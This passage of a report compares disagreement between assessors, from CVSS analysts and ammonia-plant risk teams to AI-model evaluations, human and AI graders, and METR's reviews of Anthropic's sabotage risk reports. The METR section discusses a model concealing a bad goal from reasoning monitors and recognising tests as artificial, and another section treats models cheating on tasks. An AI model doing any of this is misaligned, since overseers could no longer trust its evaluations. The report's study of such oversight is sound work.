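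This is a whole-process comparison, since each bank used its own data and models, yet the spread is far smaller than in ASSURANCE. Banks have had to get supervisors' approval for their models, and the capital ratio combines thousands of loans, so errors on individual borrowers partly cancel out. Errors that a bank makes in the same direction on most of its loans do not cancel out, and these are level noise.

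### Security analysts scoring the same flaw

Security analysts commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and companies use the scores to decide which flaws to repair first. In version 3.1, the analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

The formula itself adds no noise, but one different answer can change the score considerably. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a system, without a password or a user's help, scores 9.8, which is rated critical. If another analyst answers seven questions the same way but thinks the attack is difficult to carry out, the score falls to 8.1, which is rated high.

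Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the system's questions inconsistently even for widespread types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again in a follow-up, 68 percent gave different severity ratings from their first. That figure counts people, so it doesn't mean that 68 percent of the ratings changed. It does show that occasion noise is common even when the scale is fixed and the questions are narrow.

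### Why whole assessments spread more

The CVSS analysts, like the fingerprint examiners, had a prepared case and a short list of permitted answers. The chemical engineers had to make a series of choices, whose results are multiplied together in a risk calculation. Suppose a calculation has four steps, and two teams typically differ by a factor of 3 at each. If the differences are independent, some will cancel, and the final answers will typically differ by a factor of about 9. If they all point the same way, as they might when one team is pessimistic throughout, the final answers will differ by a factor of 81.

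The two rounds of ASSURANCE give more direct evidence of how shared facts affect disagreement than any comparison between professions, because the same teams assessed the same accidents with and without those facts. For pipes, the spread between the teams' estimates fell from a factor of 22 to a factor of 4, a drop that a comparison using only the shared file would have hidden. The spread for tanks and unloading arms didn't change, which shows that a common file isn't enough if it leaves out the numbers that matter most.

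Some of the large spread between whole assessments isn't noise in the strict sense, because teams that define "catastrophic rupture" differently are assessing different accidents. Agreeing on a definition would remove that part of the spread without improving anyone's judgment. But differing definitions affect people living near the plant in the same way as noise, because they get one team's answer based on that team's definition.

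Exercises like these can also exaggerate ordinary disagreement. Some of the confusion about pipe lengths arose because the teams had little contact with the plant's staff, who would normally correct such mistakes. On the other hand, the ASSURANCE teams met at workshops, agreed on some assumptions and discussed each other's lists of accidents before calculating anything, which probably made their results more alike than if they had worked separately.

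A single team's stated margin of error also cannot replace a second team's assessment. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team gave a range for its own uncertainty. Those ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates.

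## Different testers measuring the same AI model

People who test an AI model, like the engineers who analysed the ammonia plant, make many choices before they get a result. Government institutes have run joint tests to find out how much these choices matter. An international network ran three, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and Singapore and South Korea published one of their own in June 2026.

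### Three institutes, one model

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a language model that anyone can download. One test was a set of school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 96.4 percent from the US, 94.8 from the UK and 89.9 from Singapore.

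The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. Correcting these raised Singapore's score to 96.2 percent and lowered the model's apparent failure rate from 10.1 percent to 3.8. Without the other two scores, Singapore might never have noticed the problem.

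The second test measured reading comprehension and included questions whose answers were not in the text. The institutes deliberately prepared the model in different ways. The UK gave it basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US wrote detailed instructions, told the model to reason step by step, and got 82.7. The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, but their published margins of error are 0.4 and 0.3 points. Engineering teams' stated margins were too narrow in the same way.

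For the cybersecurity tests in February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on the instructions in advance, and the UK ran the main tests on one software platform. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this arrangement with faster and more robust reviews. The arrangement avoids disagreement over settings, but because only one institute ran the main tests, it doesn't show how much a second institute's results would have differed.

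### The same attempts, counted differently

In July 2025 the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office studied how test settings affect a model's results. They had two openly available models attempt 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 easier ones, starting from a common set-up and varying one setting at a time. They found that most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the model's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text the model could process on each task produced almost no extra successes.

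A higher temperature, which makes output more random, reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. The full report and the summary on UK AISI's website differ on which model was affected. The exercise covered few models and few variations, so it doesn't show that settings are generally unimportant.

Luck mattered more than most of these settings. Each model attempted each puzzle ten times. Of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. Two testers who each made a single attempt would often get different results on those puzzles, even with identical set-ups. Ten attempts reduced the uncertainty little more than five did.

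A tester must also decide how to summarise repeated attempts. If one tester counts every puzzle the first model solved at least once, and another counts only those it solved every time, their scores will differ by 57 percentage points. The lower score is more informative for a company that needs reliable work, but the higher one may matter more to someone worried about hackers, who can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

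### Two institutes build the same test

The 2026 exercise comes closest to a noise audit of AI testing. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues report that the Singaporean and Korean institutes each built a testing system for the same 12 office tasks, six written by each institute. In one task, the model had to send meeting notes to everyone who had attended, including guests from another firm, without revealing that its own firm was considering suing them.

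Both institutes tested the same three models, ran each task ten times per model, and used the same AI model to grade the results against the same criteria. The software around the models differed. Korea connected some tasks to live services that Singapore simulated. Another AI model played the human user, and the two systems brought it into the conversation in different ways. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps, and Korea after 150 messages.

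The table shows how many runs out of 60 met every criterion for both correctness and safety. Singapore excluded 17 runs from its percentages because they reached the limit. They count as failures here so that all the figures are comparable.

| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's system | Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
| Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Singapore | C | 14 | 16 |
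| Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
| Korea | B | 20 | 19 |
| Korea | C | 10 | 11 |

The table is more encouraging than Baek and colleagues' conclusion that results are hard to reproduce with independently built systems. In five of the six rows the institutes differ by at most two runs, which could easily be chance, and they rank the models in the same order on both sets of tasks. The exception is Model B on the Singaporean tasks, where the gap of 14 runs is probably too large to be chance. That gap comes from correctness, because Model B met all the safety criteria in 60 runs on one system and 59 on the other.

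Testers can get similar totals for a model and still disagree about particular tasks. Model C's totals on the Singaporean tasks were 14 and 16, but on one of those tasks, passing on files to new employees, it succeeded eight times out of ten on Korea's system and at most four times on Singapore's.

The choice of measure matters too. When models were ranked by the share of individual correctness criteria they met on the Korean tasks, Model B came first on Singapore's system and Model A on Korea's. This may be partly because Singapore left out the unfinished runs, in which models had probably done badly.

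### One evaluator, several scores

A single organisation can also get very different scores for one model from the same runs. On the Korean tasks, Korea's system rated Model B as meeting 91 percent of the individual safety criteria. The model met every applicable safety criterion in 53 percent of the runs where safety could be judged, and was both fully safe and fully correct in 32 percent of all runs.

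An evaluator also needs a rule for attempts in which the model cheats by getting a passing result without doing the task as intended. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A hypothetical evaluator might estimate this at 70 hours if it counts cheating as success and 11 hours if it counts cheating as failure. Neither rule is obviously right, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task but might have been able to do it honestly.

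The help a model gets also affects its score, as the reading test showed. Giving every model the same plain set-up makes the comparison fair, but tuning the set-up to one model gives better evidence of the best that model can do, which may matter more in a test of dangerous abilities.

These gaps become noise when several testers try to answer the same question without an agreed method and each publishes only one number. They are not noise if the evaluator publishes all the figures and explains what produced the differences, because readers can then choose the figure that answers their question.

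Suppose a developer's safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, but did not mention cheating. For the imaginary model above, one competent tester might report 11 hours and another 70, so the safeguards would depend on who did the testing. The ammonia-plant teams had the same difficulty with the phrase "catastrophic rupture". Setting the scoring rule in advance would remove this disagreement, though the rule could still be a bad one.

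### People grading the answers

Many safety tests have no answer key, so someone has to judge whether a response is acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise, which tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten, and Japan and Australia also ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin. Each institute graded the responses in one to three languages. The models' safeguards generally seemed slightly weaker in languages other than English.

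This design mixes differences between languages with differences between graders. If the people grading Japanese responses were stricter than those grading French ones, the model would look less safe in Japanese. Despite detailed guidance, the institutes found room for interpretation even within one language. Vij and colleagues report that graders sometimes changed their judgment when they saw the same item again, which is occasion noise, but they did not measure how often this happened.

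*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement between expert graders. Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about mental health problems, without knowing which model had written each response. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practising together.

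The ICC, the share of variation that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. It was lowest for "boundaries", which covers how clearly the AI explained its limits and recommended professional help, and highest for active listening. All eight values are poor by the usual standards.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but in their table disagreement was marginally higher for responses about hallucinations. The average distance from the panel's mean was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest was 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The psychiatrists disagreed more about the most dangerous topics, but only by about a tenth of a point.

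These distances also suggest that the very low ICCs exaggerate the disagreement. A typical rating was about half a point from the panel's mean on a five-point scale. Most responses got fairly good marks, and ICCs are lower when cases are similar.

The psychiatrists' average ratings show where they differed most:

| Quality | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
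| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |

Psychiatrist C gave 92 percent of the responses a 2 for boundaries. C later explained in an interview that a high mark required the AI to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Most of the disagreement on boundaries is therefore level noise, caused by this difference in standards.

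### Can incompatible outlooks be averaged?

From the interviews, Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible outlooks. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, B asked whether the response would encourage the user to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI could not know. On this view, an average of the three ratings matches no clinician's judgment, and an AI model trained on the averages would learn a standard that nobody had chosen. Longer discussion would produce conformity or force someone to give up a defensible position.

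This is a strong argument against treating an average as correct, but the evidence doesn't show that all the disagreement was principled. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. They also explained their ratings after finishing them, and may have made their decisions sound more consistent than they were.

In the rubric Jafari and colleagues printed, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, yet they read C's high harm scores as a sign that C thought the responses more dangerous than the other psychiatrists did. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C was the strictest on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm, which doesn't fit the single demanding outlook the paper describes.

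Some of the disagreement may also be easier to settle than the paper suggests. Whoever commissions the ratings could decide whether a response must state that it comes from an AI, and C and A could both apply that rule even if they disagreed with it. That would be a policy choice, but so is relying on one psychiatrist's ratings, though less visibly.

### AI models as graders

Tests now produce far more output than people can read, so testers often use another AI model as a judge. In the July 2025 exercise, two AI judges and human graders decided whether AI agents had behaved safely on tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. On average across languages, one judge disagreed with the human verdict on about 23 percent of tasks and the other on about 28 percent. In the language with the most disagreement, the rates were 36 and 41 percent.

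About 35 percent of the agents' attempts passed. If the judges had passed the same proportion, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55 percent of tasks, and kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, would be roughly 0.5 for the better judge and 0.4 for the other. Kappa was similar in a study cited in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), averaging 0.49 between people and an AI judge when they compared two answers and 0.31 when they scored each answer separately.

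The AI judges were usually more lenient than people. Some passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while people failed it for going that far. For Mandarin, though, both AI judges were stricter than the human graders. The organisers conclude that AI judges are less reliable than people, but a disagreement between the two doesn't show which was wrong. Human graders also disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful, and some chose "not applicable" more readily than others. A fair comparison would also measure how often two people disagree on these tasks.

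Agreement was much higher in the Singapore–Korea exercise. People checked the AI judge on a tenth of the runs and agreed with it on 99.3 percent of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6 percent in Korea's. The criteria were narrow questions of fact, such as whether an email contained a particular password. Because people were checking whether the judge had applied the criteria correctly, they may have seen its answers first, which would raise agreement.

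Even when testers agree on most single criteria, they can also disagree more often about whole runs. Singapore's sample of 36 runs had three disputed criteria out of 408, but each was in a different run, so agreement on complete runs was 91.7 percent. Korea's sample had 18 disputed criteria, which could have affected up to half of its runs. Both institutes used the same judge, so their results can't show how much a different judge would have changed the scores.

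Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, compared AI and expert graders assessing models' dangerous abilities. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics. The defence score measures how well a model resists increasingly insistent requests for dangerous help, and the harm score measures how usable its answers are when it gives in. Three experts agreed closely, with an ICC of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. These figures are far above the psychiatrists', probably because whether someone could act on an answer is a more concrete question, and perhaps because the responses varied more.

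The AI judge ranked responses in roughly the same order as the experts, with correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But its scores were higher by 23.8 points for defence and 18.4 points for harm on a 100-point scale, so it made the models look both harder to break and more dangerous once broken. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk, which is sensible because a shift of 20 points could easily move a model across a fixed threshold.

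They also found that AI judges from five model families agreed well on defence but much less on harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study by National Research Council Canada for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, reports that disagreement between AI judges varies with the criterion and the type of harm. An overall agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to agreement on any particular test. Judges who agree closely may also be making the same mistake, as fingerprint examiners did on one distorted print.

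An AI judge may also be inconsistent with itself. In July 2025, one judge identified that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Another study cited in the multilingual survey found that AI judges were inconsistent across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3. A response's grade should not change when only its language does, so this inconsistency is noise in the judge.

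### Scores and risk decisions

None of these studies measured whether reviewers would agree on a final decision about a model's risk. The network warned that its February 2025 results did not indicate whether any model was unsafe or fit for release. Two institutes could obtain identical scores and disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable, or obtain very different scores and reach the same decision, as the engineering teams did when they all found that the ammonia plant exceeded the Dutch limit. How much a gap in scores affects the decision depends on how close the model is to the threshold and how much weight each reviewer gives the test.

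## Different reviewers giving a verdict on the same AI model's risk

The clearest public cases of two bodies judging the same AI model's risk involve Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. METR published reviews of three of Anthropic's risk reports, in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, and agreed with the verdict each time. Nobody designed these reviews to measure disagreement, and two of the three concern the same model. Two assessors who disagreed on 27 percent of cases would still agree on three in a row about 39 percent of the time.

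### Agreement on verdicts and on reasons

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and found the evidence strong enough overall to support the conclusion. Its main doubt was about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might not need to reason in writing about something as simple as concealing a bad goal, in which case people monitoring its written reasoning would see no sign of it.

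The second report covered the same kind of risk from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it raised two major objections to the reasoning: the model might recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial, so good behaviour in them would prove little, and Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

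The third review covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. One objection was that AI could dramatically speed up AI research before automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

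METR rated its agreement with Anthropic's individual claims as well as with the verdicts. The table counts the claims that support each verdict, and leaves out those about other models, the wider industry and future reports.

| Report | Verdict of very low risk | Supporting claims: agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, sabotage | Agree | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage (first version) | Agree | 8 | 4 | 1 |
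| Opus 4.6, automated research | Agree | 1 | 0 | 1 |

METR did not reject any of these claims outright. In the third report, it agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research but was unsure whether that was enough to make the risk low.

METR says it would likely have disagreed with the third verdict if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own test results, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer who has to decide before a model's release doesn't have that evidence from public use. Given only the original report, the two organisations would probably have reached different verdicts, though METR might have concluded only that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low, not that the risk was high.

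### Sixteen employees and one question

For the third report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Opus 4.6 had scored too close to the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to show the limit of its abilities. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

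The first answers amount to a small, unplanned noise audit. Eleven employees thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. If we count both "likely" and "already possible" as a yes, 55 of the 120 possible pairs of employees disagreed, or 46 percent.

Anthropic then questioned the five who had not answered "unlikely". Four changed their answers, and the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic said the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. So some of the original disagreement was probably about what the question meant, like the engineers' disagreement over "catastrophic rupture".

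METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also did not follow up with the other eleven, so if any of them had misread the question and underrated the model, nobody would have found out. The near-unanimous final result is therefore weak evidence that 16 people had independently reached the same view.

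The survey also could not measure how closely the "unlikely" group agreed, because "unlikely" was the lowest answer available and covered any probability below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent.

### Why the reviews probably understate disagreement

Before forming its own view, METR read Anthropic's list of ways a model might cause a catastrophe, along with Anthropic's evidence and conclusion. That may have pulled METR's judgment towards Anthropic's. The engineering teams at the ammonia plant, by contrast, each drew up their own list of possible accidents.

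The two organisations also worked through their disagreements before publishing. An earlier version of METR's review of the pilot listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. The discussion improved the report. For example, Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach the model to hide its thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised the report. But a noise audit would have needed both organisations' answers from before the discussion.

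The pilot had a second reviewer, a team within Anthropic that tests the company's safety arguments. Bowman and colleagues report that both reviews endorsed the level of risk but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the internal team had access to all the same information as the people who wrote the report. The two reviews were not independent, however, because the internal team worked for Anthropic and METR received a draft of the internal review near the start of its own work.

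For the two 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication, because the process was still a pilot. There is no sign that it vetoed any of METR's reviews, and METR could tell the public that a review was under way, so a review that never appeared would have been noticeable. But readers can't be sure that published reviews are typical of all the reviews a developer might receive. METR wants future agreements to allow the developer only to remove sensitive information.

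The models may also have been easy cases. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such a report, so no decision depended on the pilot's verdict. As with the ammonia plant that far exceeded the Dutch limit, agreement on these models doesn't show how often METR and Anthropic would agree about a model close to a threshold.

Reviewers who use the same wording may still disagree about the risk. METR's reviews give no probability for "very low", so one reader might take it to mean one chance in a hundred and another to mean one in ten thousand.

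METR's job was to find weaknesses, and any careful critic of a long document will find some. The number of objections therefore probably exaggerates how far METR's own reasoning would have differed from Anthropic's if it had started from scratch. A second outside reviewer would help show which objections were obvious and which were particular to METR. With only one, the only comparison is between METR and Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, so the difference between them mixes noise with any bias on Anthropic's part.

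### Two versions are not a repeat test

METR published reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which it received on 11 February and 3 March 2026. Its verdict stayed the same, but it moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. It also dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

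Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments, so the case had changed between the two ratings. That explains the change of rating well enough without occasion noise. One of the objections METR dropped after the revision was that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a source of dangerous goals.

METR also had its first review when it wrote the second, and sent both to Anthropic together on 4 March. A reviewer who updates an earlier list of objections will mostly repeat the ones that still apply. The stable verdict is therefore weak evidence of whether METR would reach the same conclusion if it had not seen the first review.

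The two versions of the automated research review are even less like a repeat test. METR shared both with Anthropic on 27 April. In the second, it removed one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to correct them. The significant issue was that Anthropic had counted the employee who never directly answered the survey question as a "no".

Anthropic's decision to question the five employees again was one piece of evidence that METR judged in both the sabotage review and the automated research review. Both times, METR called the possible pressure on the employees a minor issue. The two judgments are consistent, but METR probably still remembered its first opinion a few weeks later.

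### Seven graders and their unpublished grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides better data on disagreement, although it grades companies rather than models. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on the safety practices of nine AI companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven experts in AI research and policy then graded the companies from the same evidence sheets.

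The experts gave each company one letter grade per domain, using a scale based on absolute standards, though not every expert graded every domain. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The Index gives OpenAI's score as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C seems to be correct, since the other scores are rounded down to the next grade.

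The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The reviewers' comments include at least one disagreement, about governance. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others thought it relevant that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies received an F in the domain.

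If the institute published the grades with the names removed, they would amount to a noise audit of judgments about companies. An analyst could split the experts' disagreement into level noise and pattern noise, but would need to know that the experts had not discussed their grades first, and would have to allow for experts who skipped some domains. If the harshest graders handled one domain, every company would look worse in it.

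The grades would also show how much confidence the ranking deserves. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If one of three experts grading a domain raised Alibaba Cloud by a single step, say from a D to a D+, its overall score would rise by about 0.017, enough to reverse that order. Larger gaps are less easily reversed but may still be uncertain. Suppose four experts graded each domain and, after removing each expert's average harshness, their grades for a company varied randomly with a standard deviation of one full letter. The gap between two companies' overall scores would then have a standard error of about 0.29, slightly more than the 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

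Some of the spread would be by design, because the institute let experts choose their own weights so that they could use their judgment. It acknowledges that this makes full consistency harder. An expert who cares most about external testing and one who cares most about internal controls may both be reasonable, but a company will still want to know whether its grade depends on which experts were on the panel.

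The grades could not reveal errors that all the experts shared. The institute also relies mainly on public information and company statements, which it can't independently verify.

### Two ratings of the same safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, also rates companies' published safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous models. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence in the safety frameworks domain, but the Index's experts do all the scoring. This is close to a paired comparison, because two groups have judged the same companies' frameworks under the same headings.

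The gap between the Index's score and SaferAI's doesn't directly measure how much they disagree. It might reflect a real disagreement about a framework, or only a different idea of what deserves a C. They may also have rated different versions of a framework, since the Index stopped collecting evidence in early June, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July, and a company could have revised its framework in between.

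Comparing how the two groups rank the companies avoids the problem of their different scales. Five of the nine companies had published frameworks, and the Index graded Anthropic's B-, OpenAI's C+, Google DeepMind's C, Meta's C- and xAI's D. A matching order would show that the two groups agreed on which frameworks were better, but not whether any was good enough. Because there are only five companies and the groups share much of their evidence, even a perfect match would only modestly support either rating.

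Even where both concern Anthropic, METR's verdicts and the Index's grades are about different things. METR judged the risk from particular models, while the Index graded the company's practices, including its whistleblowing policy and military contracts. A company with poor practices can release a model too weak to cause a catastrophe, so METR's "very low" and the Index's C+ for Anthropic could both be right.

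## Ways to reduce disagreement, and what they cost

The simplest way to reduce noise is to average several assessors' judgments, as the Future of Life Institute does with its experts' grades for each company. Overestimates and underestimates then partly cancel. If the assessors' errors are independent, the noise in the average equals one assessor's noise divided by the square root of the number of assessors. Using two assessors therefore cuts noise by 29 percent, four by 50 percent, and sixteen by 75 percent.

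### Averaging independent judgments

Averaging the answers of different people reduces level, pattern and occasion noise. In the worked example with three assessors, the corrected system noise was 6.9 points, and averaging the answers of four people from the same staff would reduce it to about 3.5. If one person judged the case four times without remembering it, averaging those answers would reduce only the occasion noise and leave 6.7 points, so asking the same reviewer again is a poor substitute for asking someone else.

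Averaging also makes yes/no decisions more consistent, except when a case sits exactly on the cutoff. If a case's average score is one standard deviation of noise from the cutoff, two single assessors would disagree about it 27 percent of the time, but two panels of four would disagree only 4 percent of the time. For a case on the cutoff, both figures are 50 percent.

Four assessors also cost four times as much as one. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that reducing noise isn't always worth the cost, but that it probably is when deciding, for example, how much to pay for a company. An organisation could save money by sending only cases near the cutoff to extra assessors.

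Errors are rarely independent, because assessors share training, tools and sometimes a misleading file. If r is the correlation between two assessors' errors and n is the number of assessors, then

error of the average² = error of one assessor² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The table applies this to assessors who are each typically wrong by 6 points.

| Assessors averaged | No correlation | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
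|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

If assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, each assessor's typical error of 6 points combines a shared error of 3.3 points and an individual error of 5.0 (the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total). A noise audit measures only the individual part. Averaging four people's judgments halves that part to 2.5 points, so two panels of four would look very consistent, but each would still typically be wrong by 4.1 points.

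### Tests of pooled judgments in medicine

When the right answer is known, researchers can measure how much pooling doctors' diagnoses can help. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students independently rank possible diagnoses. They merged the lists, giving each person's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. They counted a list as correct if its top three included the right answer.

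Individuals were correct 62.5 percent of the time, pairs about 75 percent, groups of five about 80 percent and groups of nine 85.6 percent. Going from one person to two gave more than half the gain of going from one to nine. Even pairs of doctors from other fields did better than single specialists on cases in the specialists' own field, with 77.7 percent correct against 66.3 percent.

Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points when each person could contribute only one diagnosis and the merged list could contain only one, so the merged list did better not only because it was longer. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* objects that people had to decide whether each diagnosis matched the right answer, which adds disagreement. Two of Barnett's team reached a kappa of 0.70 on trial sets, and then one of them marked everything. That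 marker's habits applied to individuals and groups alike, so they probably don't explain the gap. A bigger limitation is that the cases came with the relevant facts already gathered, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to gather them first.

Studies of medical images also support combining independent judgments. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used three voting rules to combine radiologists' independent readings of mammograms, and the combined readings detected more cancers than single radiologists did under every rule. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of lower-back X-rays, pooled ratings were more accurate than the average reader, but less accurate than the best reader when the group's members differed widely in skill. An organisation should therefore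 rely more heavily on its best assessors if it can identify them, which requires a record of right answers.

### Writing before talking

Averaging works best on independent opinions. In the worked example, A, B and C scored one case at 54, 64 and 62, when the true score was 55. Suppose they compare notes and each moves halfway to their average of 60. Their scores become 57, 62 and 61. The noise halves, from 4.3 points to 2.2, and the mean squared error falls from 43.7 to 29.7. But the average is still 60, five points too high. The discussion makes the individual scores more accurate overall but doesn't improve the group's answer, and anyone who measured the disagreement afterwards would find only half of it.

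Experiments have produced both effects. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a guessing game in which players saw the answers of others in their group of six. Their median error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one round and to 9.8 after another. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that when a group starts with a biased view, answers bunch more tightly around it after people see each other's estimates, so the members seem to agree on a value that may be far from the truth.

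In most conversations, some people have more influence than others. If B were the boss and the others moved halfway to B's 64, the average would rise to 62. If A were the boss, it would fall to 57, which is more accurate, but only because A happened to be nearly right.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to find out when unequal influence helps. Groups were more likely to improve through interaction when a few members started with extremely high estimates. When the first estimates followed a bell curve, groups did better if everyone had an equal voice. A single wild estimate can dominate a plain average, but if a group relies on one influential member, that member is unlikely to be the one who gave the wildest estimate. A wild estimate would also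 have little effect on the median of the written answers, which requires no discussion.

Discussion can still correct mistakes of fact, as it did when the engineering teams settled the length of a pipe. A sensible order is for everyone to write down an answer, discuss it, and then write a second one, with the organisation keeping both. This takes more time, and some people will dislike having their first answers kept.

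### Scales, reference cases and separate scores

Level noise often arises because assessors understand the same scale differently. Managers, for example, differ on what "outstanding" means. Sibony says that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance, and the rest is noise. If that is right and the noise is independent between raters, an organisation would need to average nine raters' scores before performance accounted for three quarters of the result. Sibony recommends asking managers to compare two employees instead of rating each one on a scale, because relative judgments tend to be less noisy.

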